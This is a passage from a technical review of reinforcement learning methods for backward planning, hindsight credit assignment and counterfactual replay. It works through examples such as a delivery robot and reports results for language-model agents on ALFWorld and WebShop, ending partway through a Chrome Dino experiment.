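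For example, suppose the robot learned its backward model while taking the short route on 90% of mornings, when 22% of deliveries were late. It then starts taking each route equally often, and 30% are late. If it keeps planning backward from each day's outcome with the old model, late arrivals count 0.30/0.22 = 1.36 times as much as they should, and on-time arrivals 0.70/0.78 = 0.90 times. If the robot learned only from these updates, the value of the short route would settle at about 0.72 instead of 0.8, and the long route at about 0.50 instead of 0.6. Real trips would move the values back toward the correct ones. Replay would avoid the problem because the stored transitions have the right proportions of late and on-time arrivals for each route.

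Recall traces need an up-to-date model for a different reason. In the earlier example, the robot with the lamp and the button presses the useful button 1% of the time, and given an open door, the backward model gives the button a probability of 2%. An agent that copied the model's proportions exactly would press the button 2% of the time. If it retrained the model and copied it again, it would press the button about 4% of the time, and after seven rounds more than half of the time. Without retraining, it would stay at 2%. Goyal and colleagues' agent also learns from real rewards, so it doesn't rely on copying alone. However, they found that training the backward model directly on the agent's latest paths was unstable because the paths kept changing, so they trained it on a store of high-reward states.

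Few of the experiments measure this problem directly. Aminmansour and colleagues collected the data for their main tests under a fixed policy, partly to avoid the problem. When they retrained the models every 32 steps during learning, multi-step backward planning still did better than the other methods in Catcher and Puddleworld. But retraining generally helped the forward planners more and made some backward planners much worse.

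### Reverse imagination from a fixed log

The problem is smaller for an *offline* agent, which learns from a fixed log of somebody else's decisions. The frequencies that the backward model has to learn don't change, because the log doesn't. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) take states from the log, generate paths that could have led to them, and add these paths to the data for an ordinary offline algorithm.

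Model error is again the reason to plan backward. Suppose a log from a maze contains no collisions, so it doesn't show where the walls are. A forward model may generate a shortcut through a wall to a place that looks valuable, and an offline agent can't test the shortcut. A path generated backward from a logged state always ends at a state that somebody reached, although the path itself may still be impossible.

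Wang and colleagues used 24 standard tasks, with three runs of each, and their method was best or about equal to the best on 16. They also ran it with a forward model in place of the reverse one. Here are 5 of the 12 maze tasks from that comparison, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert:

| Task | Reverse model | Forward model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, U-shaped maze | 139.5 | 8.1 | 41.1 |
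| Moving point, medium maze | 82.4 | 93.6 | 9.7 |
| Moving point, large maze | 83.1 | −2.5 | 38.3 |
| Four-legged robot, U-shaped maze | 68.7 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 41.2 | 17.8 | 0.0 |

The reverse model scored higher than the forward model on 9 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that forward imagination did well in the medium maze because fewer obstacles stand between the agent and the goal. Other methods with forward models also did well on walking and running tasks without obstacles, where Wang and colleagues' method was best on only 6 of 12. Reverse imagination therefore seems most useful where a wrong prediction can take an imagined path through a wall. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a log containing some good outcomes to work back from.

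*Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (2024) extends the idea by generating paths from states that an expert never visited to states in the expert's demonstrations, so that the learner can find its way back to them. Qing, Chi and colleagues (2025) argue in *BiTrajDiff* that going backward alone is not enough. In their example, a log covers two rooms but contains no path through the door between them. Methods that generated paths in only one direction, forward or backward, rarely produced one that crossed. Their method produces such paths by separately generating a past and a future for the same state near the door and joining them. They report better results than earlier ways of adding data on the same family of benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used.

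*Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies another kind of reversal to pairs of robot tasks that undo each other. The method takes a real step from one state to another, predicts the action that would take the robot back, and uses a forward model to check that the action would work before adding the reversed step to the data. Which action would return the robot to a state is a what-if question, so the answer doesn't depend on how the robot usually got there.

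Backward prediction can also help an agent that never plans backward. *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a world model for robot control, learns to predict the previous state as an extra training task, to give its internal representation more structure. The robot then plans using only the forward model.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that backward planning remains much less common than forward planning. The paper studies a Sokoban agent with no built-in model or planning procedure. The agent's internal activity suggested that it had learned to build parts of its plans backward, from the targets to the boxes.

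## Experiments on giving credit to past actions in hindsight

Backward planning passes information about an outcome back to the states that could have led to it, but an agent also has to work out how much each action contributed. Luck makes this *credit assignment* difficult. The long route is the worse choice for the delivery robot, yet the parcel arrives on time on 60% of the mornings when the robot takes that route. An agent that reinforces every action that precedes a success will reinforce the long route each time this happens. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) points out that an agent often has to judge its actions from a single episode, although a fair judgement would consider how the episode could have gone with different luck.

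### How much more common an action is before a success

A value function estimates how an action will affect the future return. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) proposed instead to estimate how relevant an action was to an outcome that has already occurred. Their method, HCA, compares h(a | s, outcome), the probability that the agent took action a in state s given what happened later, with π(a | s), the probability that the policy picks a in s. If h/π is above 1, the action is more common before this outcome than in general.

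In the earlier example of the lamp and the button, this same ratio was about 1 for the useless lamp flash and about 2 for the button.

When the outcome is simply success, written G, Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s, G) = π(a | s) P(G | s, a) / P(G | s),

and dividing by π(a | s) leaves

h(a | s, G) / π(a | s) = P(G | s, a) / P(G | s).

The ratio is therefore the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and succeeds 45% of the time after one and 15% after the other. Its chance of success before choosing is 30%. The better action accounts for 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 75% of the successes, so its ratio is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. Dividing 0.45 by 0.30 gives the same result. The other action's ratio is 0.5.

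HCA multiplies each later reward by this ratio to estimate the value of every available action, including those the agent didn't take. When the robot is on time, its estimate moves towards 0.8/0.78 = 1.03 for the short route and 0.6/0.78 = 0.77 for the long one, whichever route it took. When it is late, both estimates move towards 0. With a step of one tenth, three late mornings in a row lower the estimate for the short route from 0.8 to 0.58 and for the long route from 0.6 to 0.44. The robot still prefers the short route, unlike the robot in the first section, which updated only the route it had taken and ended up preferring the long route after the same three mornings.

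The protection depends on past experience, because to know the ratios the robot must already have learned which route more often precedes an on-time arrival. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as an ordinary prediction task, in which a network learns to guess the action from the current state and a later one. It lists learning this from limited data as an open problem. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) also describes a version of HCA that uses the return in place of the later state.

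For an agent that learns from its own actions, the ratio contains only what-if probabilities, so it is identifiable and doesn't depend on how delays on the two routes are related. For the same reason, it can't show whether the long route would have been on time this morning. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested HCA on illustrative tasks, where it handled several known difficulties of credit assignment.

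### A baseline that takes account of the weather

Many agents adjust their policy directly instead of learning a value for each action. After an episode, they change the probability of the action they took, using the update

∇ log π(a | s) × (R − b),

where R is the return, b is a *baseline*, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. A result above the baseline makes the action more likely, and a result below it makes the action less likely. If b doesn't depend on the action, it has no effect on the average update, because

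Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

A good baseline reduces the noise. The usual choice is the value of the state, which is 0.78 at the depot. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) also lets the baseline use information from later in the episode, to separate skill from luck.

Suppose again that it snows on 10% of mornings, that snow makes both routes late, and that the robot learns about the snow only after setting off. The expected return is 0 on snowy mornings and 0.78/0.9 = 0.87 on the others. With these two baselines, a late arrival in the snow counts as 0 − 0 = 0, so the robot doesn't change its policy. With the ordinary baseline, it would count as −0.78 against whichever route the robot took. Averaged over all mornings, the short route still scores 0.02 and the long route −0.18, but the variance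 of the signal falls from 0.17 to 0.10.

The condition is that the later information must not help predict the action once we know the state. Snow meets this condition because the robot chose the short route 90% of the time on both snowy mornings and the rest, so the sum above is still zero within each group. If the baseline instead uses the mileage, which reveals the route, it becomes 0.8 after the short route and 0.6 after the long one. Each route then scores zero on average against its own baseline, so the robot never learns that the short route is better.

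Mesnard and colleagues train their agent to extract useful information from an episode while preventing that information from revealing the agent's actions. They prove that the resulting updates have low variance, and they test the method, called CCA, on illustrative and harder problems.

CCA does part of what abduction does, but without a structural causal model, because the robot can observe snow, which is part of the morning's noise. The baseline is an ordinary average from the log, so the robot doesn't have to assume anything about how delays on the two routes are related. HCA's requirement is the opposite of CCA's, because HCA learns about an action only from outcomes that are more likely after some actions than others.

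### When the outcome gives the action away

An outcome can also contain too much information for HCA. Suppose the robot's final state includes its battery level, which is always lower after the long route. If the parcel is on time and the battery is low, the robot must have taken the long route. Since the policy takes that route one time in ten, its ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, and the short route's ratio is 0. These ratios give the right value on average, because 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6. But a single on-time arrival by the long route counts as 10, and the robot again judges each route only by the mornings when it took it, which HCA was meant to avoid.

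In 2023, Meulemans and colleagues proposed a remedy called COCOA, short for counterfactual contribution analysis. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains, COCOA measures an action's contribution to a learned representation of the rewarding event rather than to the state in which the reward arrives. If the representation records only that the parcel was on time, the long route's ratio is 0.77 again, whatever the battery level. The same paper notes that CCA and COCOA both need a learned model, which it replaces with an exact but less general test that counts how often events occur together. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) instead spreads the reward over all the steps, using Shapley values calculated in a structural causal model.

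### Rescoring a language model's actions

Most of the 2026 work applies these ideas to language models that act as agents, and two benchmarks appear repeatedly. ALFWorld is a simulated household with tasks such as cooling a potato and putting it on the dining table. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. In both, the agent acts through text and receives a reward only at the end.

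The standard training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It runs the same task several times and gives every action in a run the same credit, which is the run's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight runs succeed, each action in a successful run gets about +1.7 and each action in a failed run about −0.6. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a wrong tool call on the third turn then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Runs often last 10 to 100 turns. In the survey, Zhang counts 56 methods published since January 2024 that assign credit more precisely in training language models.

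Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduced HCA to this setting with a method called HCAPO. An action is now a piece of text, so nobody can list the alternatives, and training a separate network to estimate h would be expensive. HCAPO uses the agent's own language model instead:

1. After a run, put the successful final state into the prompt.
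2. Calculate how probable the model finds each action that it took, averaged over the words of the action.
3. Divide this score by the average score for the run, and limit the result to a fixed range.
4. Multiply the run's discounted return by this weight, compare the result with those of other runs, and add it to GRPO's credit.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Its advantage over GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state, was much smaller, at 0.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and 1.0 on WebShop. Tan and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from earlier papers. Rescoring took only 8.3% of training time because the model doesn't have to generate new text.

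They also report that redundant actions became rarer during training. This is weak evidence, because they define an action as redundant if its hindsight score is low, and training rewards high scores. The shorter runs are more convincing. On WebShop, runs fell to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 with GRPO.

HCAPO's third step departs from HCA, because it divides by the average for the run and not by the probability that the policy gave the action. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, restore the original comparison by scoring every action twice, once with the outcome in the prompt and once without. The difference can reverse the credit. Take a run with two actions, one routine and one that looks sensible only once the outcome is known:

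| Action | Score without the outcome | Score with the outcome | HCAPO's weight | RELACE's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Sensible in hindsight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

HCAPO divides 0.9 and 0.6 by their average, 0.75. RELACE starts from the ratios 1 and 3, divides them by their average, 2, and limits the results to between 0.8 and 1.2. RELACE then compares the weighted returns of actions taken from matching states, as GiGPO does with unweighted returns.

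With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RELACE succeeded on 79.4% of WebShop tasks. Weighting by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and GiGPO reached 73.8%. These results support scoring each action twice, although the comparison with GiGPO doesn't isolate the effect of doing so, because RELACE discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.6 per step and GiGPO by 0.95. The extra scoring took 8.0% of the time per training step.

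### Reading the ratio off a group of runs

The derivation with Bayes' rule suggests a method that needs less computation because it doesn't estimate h. If the chance of success is 0.30 in one state and 0.45 in the next, the ratio for the action between them is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. It merges the runs of a task into a graph in which identical states share a node. Goal states have the value 1 and failures 0. Every other state gets the average value of the states that followed it in the runs, multiplied by 0.95 to penalize detours. The credit for a step is the logarithm of the ratio of the value after it to the value before it.

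A step that raises the state value from 0.30 to 0.45 gets a credit of log 1.5, or about 0.41, even if the run later fails, because the values come from all the runs that passed through those states. On ALFWorld, GraphHCA reached 95.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.1% for GRPO. An earlier graph method, which scores each state by its shortest observed path to the goal, reached 91.0%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average over following states with the best following state, GraphHCA fell to 90.1%, so the average seems to matter. GraphHCA also did best on Sokoban with a model that takes images as input, at 84.0% compared with 71.1% for GRPO. It only tied with the earlier graph method on WebShop with the smaller model. The calculation added 0.06% to the time per training step.

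Zhu and colleagues point out that the chance of success from a state is the policy's value function. GraphHCA's credit is therefore close to the temporal-difference error on a logarithmic scale. In this case, the hindsight ratio contains no information that a good forward value function lacks.

### Running the alternative

In a simulated environment, developers can test an action's effect more directly by going back to the decision, changing the action and seeing what happens. They can use these re-runs to diagnose failures and also to assign credit to actions during training.

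In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assign credit in hindsight with a method called TriGRPO, which stores the successful runs of a task. When another run reaches a state that a successful run visited and is about to take a different action, TriGRPO starts a branch from that state. The branch takes the successful run's action, and the agent then chooses the remaining actions itself. The branch's credit is its outcome minus the original run's outcome.

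Some stored actions succeeded by luck, but Zhao and colleagues prove that borrowing them can't lower the chance of success on average. If q is the chance of success after an action, replacing an action from the policy with one from a successful run raises the expected chance of success by the variance of q divided by its average. For the actions with chances of 0.45 and 0.15, the gain is 0.0225/0.30 = 0.075. A direct calculation gives the same result. Successful runs contain the better action 75% of the time, so copying them gives a chance of 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.375 instead of 0.30. The proof requires the two states to match in everything that affects the future.

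With a 3-billion-parameter model, TriGRPO reached a 93.8% success rate on ALFWorld, against 72.9% for GRPO. Credit from the branches accounts for only part of this gain. Removing it lowered the success rate to 89.8%, while removing a separate baseline built from past results on related tasks lowered it to 81.9%. The method helped most with hard tasks. Of 40 tasks that the untrained model never solved in 64 attempts, the agent trained with TriGRPO solved 17 in all four trials, against 7 with GRPO. Zhao and colleagues note that the method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, so it would be hard to use where actions are irreversible.

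Here are the results on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Source of the hindsight credit | Success | GRPO's score in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | The model's score for each action, given the outcome | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| RELACE | The change in that score once the outcome is known | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| GraphHCA | Success rates of states across runs | 96.9% | 73.4% |
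| TriGRPO | Branches from earlier decisions | 93.8% | 77.6% |

GRPO's score varies by about ten points, more than the spread among the four methods, so the table can't be used to rank them. TriGRPO's score is also the highest of 31 evaluations during training, which favours it over a method evaluated once at the end.

### Teams of language models

Assigning credit in a team means working out which agent's message helped. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers a maths problem. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's solo result, so the Thinker gets no credit when the Solver would have succeeded without help. The solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote,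 and Li and colleagues use this to prove that subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. CCA's baseline is valid for the same reason.

CCPO made modest gains on MATH500, a set of maths problems, where it beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points with four different models. On other tests it sometimes did much worse than the shared reward, for example scoring 45.0% against 57.5% on a maths competition. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation to produce and check the Solver's separate answers.

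Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, argue that removing an agent measures the value of having that agent, not the value of a particular message it wrote. Their method, C3, returns to the point before a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other messages. If four messages lead to success 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the time, the best one gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33.

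The criticism is consistent with Li and colleagues' proof. Chen and colleagues agree that removal shifts the credit of all the alternatives at one decision by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The shift matters when comparing credit between agents or between decisions.

In a team of two, C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit and 69.3% for one with a learned *critic*, a network that predicts value. All three methods used eight runs per problem. C3 regenerates only what comes after the changed message, so its eight runs need 10 messages instead of 16.

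The method's estimates get worse in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs for each decision into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the correlation between halves at the first decision was 0.64 for two agents and 0.01 for ten. The correlation fell because the first message had very little effect on the final result of the longer chain. The noise didn't grow nearly enough to explain the drop.

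### Can a model that knows the outcome recognise luck?

The main objection to HCAPO and RELACE is that a model shown how a run ended may rate a step highly just because it led there. Suppose a WebShop search returns 50 products, and the agent clicks on one without comparing them and happens to pick the right one. RELACE then shows the model the final page and prompts it to choose an action that leads to exactly that page. Clicking on the product is now the obvious choice, so its score jumps and the lucky guess gets a high weight. The final page reveals which action was taken, which is the problem COCOA was meant to solve.

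Chakrabarti and Indurthi accept that their scores measure relevance to the outcome, not causal contribution. Both methods limit the resulting errors by keeping the weights within a fixed range and combining them with GRPO's credit, which depends on actual results. But part of the original problem remains. Both methods ignore negative hindsight credit in successful runs, so they can't use it to penalize a bad action that happened to precede a success. They also multiply the weights by the return, so the weights have no effect in a failed run with a return of 0, even if some of its actions were good.

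GraphHCA avoids rationalisation because it counts successes instead of consulting the model. However, its formula assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. When results are random, the next state reflects luck as well as the action. In the late-morning example from the first section, the robot took the short route and had only a 0.3 chance of being on time once it reached the checkpoint. GraphHCA's formula would give the short route a ratio of 0.3/0.78 = 0.38, although the correct ratio is 0.8/0.78 = 1.03. The assumption suits a simulated household or shop, but good results there are little evidence that the method can separate luck from the action's contribution when results are highly random.

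Re-running averages over luck, but a single pair of runs, as in TriGRPO, is still noisy. If two actions each succeed half of the time, their outcomes will differ in half of the pairs. C3 reduces the noise by continuing each alternative several times. Chance events can turn out differently in each continuation, so the comparison estimates what would happen if the agent chose differently at that moment, not whether this particular run would have ended differently. Zhang proves that such comparisons are correct on average if both branches start from the same complete state and continue under the same rules.

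A text log may not contain the complete state. In Zhang's example, a hidden condition, equally likely to be on or off, determines the agent's action, and the agent always succeeds. Suppose a website has two versions that look identical in the log, and the agent clicks A on one and B on the other. If A works on both versions and B works only on the version where the agent clicked it, A is better by half a point on average. If B works on both and A works only where the agent clicked it, B is better by the same amount. Both cases produce the same log, so no method that reads only the log can determine even which action deserves more credit.

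Zhang concludes that scores such as HCAPO's and RELACE's remain proxies until someone checks them against re-runs or similar evidence. Chen and colleagues ran such a check on a learned critic. They ranked alternative messages by the average result of 16 fresh continuations each, and compared other rankings with this one. The correlation was 0.69 for C3's ranking, which came from four continuations, and only 0.29 for the critic's, even though the critic had learned from the same runs that C3 used. Chakrabarti and Indurthi leave to future work the question of how well their scores match the usefulness of actions.

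## Experiments on replaying an episode with a different action

C3 and TriGRPO re-run an episode with new random draws. Other researchers keep the random draws of the real episode and change only the action, so that the agent learns from hindsight counterfactuals.

Researchers who work on world models often use the word "counterfactual" more loosely. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that simulates "counterfactual futures" before it commits to a path. Nothing has happened yet, so the system is answering what-if questions.

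Replaying a real episode separates an action's effect from luck. The agent also does not have to invent a realistic situation, because the log contains one.

### Inferring the scenario behind a logged episode

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, start with Alice, who chose between two job offers a month ago. She has since learned a lot about both companies, so she can work out how the other job would have gone without imagining a company from scratch. The paper uses the word *scenario* for everything in an episode that the agent cannot influence. Its method, *counterfactually-guided policy search*, has three steps:

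1. Take a logged episode and infer the scenario that probably produced it.
2. Run the current policy, or a stronger planner, in that scenario.
3. Change the policy to make the most rewarding of these new episodes more likely.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this approach produces whole imagined episodes as well as an estimate of a policy's value.

If the model is perfect, scenarios inferred from observed episodes and scenarios sampled from the model give the same average result, because counterfactual outcomes averaged over episodes equal the expected outcome of the intervention. The method should help when the model's rules for the environment are correct but its distribution of scenarios is wrong.

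Buesing and colleagues tested this on a version of Sokoban in which the agent has 50 steps to push three boxes onto three targets. At each step, every tile outside a small window around the agent is blanked out with probability 0.9, so the agent has to work out the layout over time. The rules are simple, but every level must be solvable, and that depends on the whole grid. A neural network that generated levels often produced unsolvable ones. Given a full logged episode, it reliably inferred the level.

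The first experiment estimated how well three policies, from almost random to almost perfect, would perform, using only logs of random play. The error was large with invented levels and fell as the network used more of each logged episode to infer the level. Importance sampling, which reweights logged episodes by how likely the new policy would be to produce them, had a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies because random play differed too much from theirs. In the second experiment, agents did better when trained on levels inferred from whole episodes than on invented levels or levels guessed from the first observation.

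Sokoban avoids the problem of choosing a mechanism because its moves are deterministic. Once the level is known, the result of any other sequence of moves can be worked out. The researchers also gave the method the true rules and trained the inference network on levels that the agent could not see. They warn that an agent that infers the wrong scenario could blame its own actions for outcomes that were due to bad luck and become too optimistic about the alternatives.

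### Recombining parts that did not interact

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, create new experience without inferring any noise. While two billiard balls are on opposite sides of a table, they don't affect each other, so we can take one logged step, replace the first ball's motion with its motion from another step, and get a valid step that never occurred.

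The CoDA algorithm uses a learned network to estimate which parts of the state and action influence which parts of the next state. It takes two logged steps, finds a part that is independent of the rest in both, and swaps that part between them. It then checks the new combination and rejects it if, for instance, two balls would now collide. With two independent parts, 1,000 logged steps give up to 1,000² = 1,000,000 combinations.

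A swap is valid only if the parts don't interact in the original steps or in the new one. Each part must also follow the same rules in all of these steps. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one icy, where a movement recorded on the ice would be wrong in the other room. The parts must also have independent noise. If the same gusts always hit two drones, pairing one drone's gusty step with the other's calm step gives a combination that would never occur.

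In CoDA, each part keeps its own randomness, so the method doesn't have to infer how the randomness in one step would have affected the outcome of a different action. It therefore needs no assumption about the mechanism, but it also can't show whether a particular decision was a mistake.

The clearest results come from a simulated game of Pong, where the agent learned from a fixed log. Here are the average success rates over ten runs, with one artificial step for every real one:

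| Real steps in the log | Real steps only | Plus steps from a forward model | Plus CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 |

Agents trained with CoDA on 50,000 real steps did slightly better than agents trained without it on 100,000. CoDA also sped up learning in a task where the agent had to guide up to four moving objects to their targets. When the researchers instead used the same network to predict next states directly, the agent did poorly. Judging which objects affect each other was apparently easier than predicting where they would go.

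CoDA also made learning about twice as fast in two tasks with a simulated robot arm, although Pitis and colleagues supplied by hand the rule that objects more than 10 cm apart don't interact. The method needs a state that is divided into objects. In the task with moving objects, the learned network also did clearly worse than a perfect detector of interactions. *MoCoDA* (2022) extends the idea by using a learned model to predict the results of new combinations of states and actions, and treats CoDA as a special case.

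### A model that edits experience

Kim and colleagues train models to keep an episode's luck while changing its actions. Where an ordinary world model gives P(s′ | s, a), a *counterfactual world model* also takes a real step as input:

P(s′ | s, a, o), with o = (ŝ, â, ŝ′).

Here the agent actually took action â in state ŝ and reached ŝ′. The model predicts what action a would have led to in state s under the same environmental noise. The states s and ŝ can differ because, after a few steps, the imagined episode may have diverged from the real one. Kim and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to one that generates an image and one that edits an existing image.

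Editing a recorded episode can be easier than simulating a new one. To simulate a morning, the delivery robot's world model has to capture how often it snows and how traffic builds up. A counterfactual model can take the snow from the record and predict only what changes with the route. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the models considered include the correct one, the expected error of a counterfactual model falls in proportion to the number of training pairs, however complicated the noise is. An ordinary model must also learn the distribution of the noise, so in the worst case it is less accurate when the noise is complicated enough or matters much more than the action.

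There are two ways to build a counterfactual model. The first uses *paired runs*, in which a simulator plays the same step twice with the same random numbers but different actions. The model learns to predict one result from the other. Such pairs are rarely available outside a simulator.

The second uses a *diffusion model*, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Kim and colleagues train one on ordinary recordings to predict a game's next frame from the previous frames and the action. They also run a deterministic version of the procedure in reverse to recover the noise that would have generated the real next frame. They then generate the frame again from this noise with a different action. These are Pearl's three steps, with the diffusion model's noise in place of the world's luck. Because the noise comes from a real frame, the edited frame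 can be exact even if the model is wrong about how often each kind of luck occurs.

### REINFORCE Look Back

To learn from the edited episodes, Kim and colleagues adapt REINFORCE, the classic form of the policy update from the previous section, which changes an action's probability according to its return minus a baseline. An existing variant, RLOO, collects m returns from the same state, G₁ to Gₘ, and changes the policy in the direction

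(1/m) Σⱼ (Gⱼ − bⱼ) ∇ log π(aⱼ | s),

where bⱼ is the average of the other m − 1 returns. The m attempts are independent, so each has its own luck. In *REINFORCE Look Back* (RLB), one attempt is real and the others are edited copies of it. The agent draws new actions from its policy for each copy, but the environmental noise stays the same. In a longer episode, it can create new copies at every step or keep using the ones from the first step.

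If the robot takes the short route and arrives late, and its one edited copy takes the long route, the copy also arrives late in the shared-U model. The two returns are then equal, so the policy doesn't change.

Comparing alternatives on the same random numbers is an old technique for reducing variance in simulations, and Kim and colleagues cite a 1992 analysis of it. Earlier reinforcement learning methods used it with a simulator or a record of the noise. RLB uses a learned model instead, so it needs neither a simulator nor a record of the noise during training.

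### Why any consistent mechanism will do

The robot's data don't determine whether the long route would have been on time on a particular late morning, but RLB doesn't require that answer. Kim and colleagues prove that RLB's average update is correct if it uses the exact counterfactuals of any structural causal model that reproduces the environment's transition probabilities.

The three mechanisms from the earlier section show why. The table weights each mechanism's hindsight answers for the long route by the shares of late (0.2) and on-time (0.8) mornings on the short route:

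| Mechanism | Average result of the long route | Variance of the difference between routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared U | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Separate draws | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Opposed U | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.56 |

The mechanisms' predictions differ completely for the late mornings, but the differences for the on-time mornings offset this in the overall frequencies. Real mornings occur with the right frequencies whatever the true mechanism is, and applying any mechanism that fits the 0.8 and 0.6 to them gives the right frequencies for the other route.

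The variance depends on the mechanism in the agent's model, even if the true mechanism is different. If delays on the two routes were really opposed, a robot that recorded only its route and whether it was on time could still use the shared-U model and get a variance of 0.16. It would misjudge every late morning but still learn faster than with the true mechanism.

Kim and colleagues tested several mechanisms, including the Gumbel-max model, on RiverSwim, a small problem in which the agent swims against a current to reach a distant reward. All of them gave almost exactly the right average update. Compared with independent attempts, they roughly halved the variance under a nearly optimal policy but made no consistent difference under a random one. Final returns were almost identical, about 16.05 with RLB and 16.04 with RLOO.

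### When shared luck helps

Replaying an episode with the same luck removes the part of the return that doesn't depend on the agent's action. It doesn't help when luck determines which action is better. If the wrong action happens to do better one morning, it will do better in every replay of that morning, whereas independent attempts would at least average over several mornings.

Kim and colleagues express this with two standard deviations. The first, σ_luck, measures how much the policy's average return varies with the noise. The second, σ_inter, measures how much the effect of the actions varies with it. RLB is guaranteed to have no more variance than RLOO if

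σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter.

With four attempts per group, it is enough for luck to be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction, though the real threshold can be lower.

They also built a problem in which RLB should fail. One coin toss largely determines which of two actions earns the higher reward, and a second toss adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whichever action the agent takes. Without the second toss, RLB's variance was 3.45 times RLOO's. The variances were equal when the fixed amount was 1.58 times the size of the interaction, as the theory predicts for this problem, and at 3 times the size, RLB's variance was 0.35 times RLOO's. The effect on learning was smaller. Agents trained without the second toss chose the better action with probability 0.835 using RLB and 0.855 using RLOO. When the fixed amount was 3 times the size of the interaction, RLB stayed at 0.835 and RLOO fell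 to 0.790.

Making more copies of each episode doesn't solve the problem, because they all share the same luck. In the first experiment below, RLB had the lowest variance with groups of four to eight.

### Two noisy guessing games

The first experiment is a one-step game. The agent sees a number c from −10 to 10 and chooses a number a from the same range. Noise u, with standard deviation σ, shifts the choice, and the reward is

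σ² − (c − a − u)².

The best choice is a = c, which earns 0 on average, but a single result can make a worse choice look better. For example, if c is 3 and σ is 30, a = 3 earns 500 when u is 20, while a = −5 earns 864 when u is 2.

The counterfactual model is given a + u, so it only needs to subtract the old choice and add the new one, whereas an ordinary model has to learn the distribution of u. At σ = 60, the variance of RLB's updates was about 45 times lower than RLOO's. A counterfactual model learned from paired runs kept this advantage. After 10 million interactions with exact alternatives, the average reward over six runs was −25.5 with RLB and −56.9 with RLOO. CCA, which also uses hindsight in its baseline, did better than RLOO under heavy noise, but its results varied widely between runs.

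In the second game, up to 60 agents each make a guess, and all receive the same reward, which depends on the sum of their squared errors. For each agent, the others' behaviour is noise. An ordinary model has to predict the whole group's error, whereas a counterfactual model is given the total and only has to change one agent's share. The others' errors cancel exactly, so the effect of the agent's action does not depend on this noise.

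The standard methods got much worse as the group grew. With true simulations, RLB needed three extra interactions per agent for every update, and CCA did better for the same number of interactions. With learned counterfactual models, trained on paired runs, RLB needed only one real interaction per update and overtook CCA.

### The dinosaur game

The third experiment tests the method that needs no paired runs. It uses Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur has to avoid cacti and birds. Kim and colleagues changed the game so that the right response to an obstacle could be to jump, duck or stand still. They trained a diffusion model on 1,000 recorded episodes and used it both as an ordinary world model, with new noise for each imagined episode, and as a counterfactual one, with noise recovered from the real episode.

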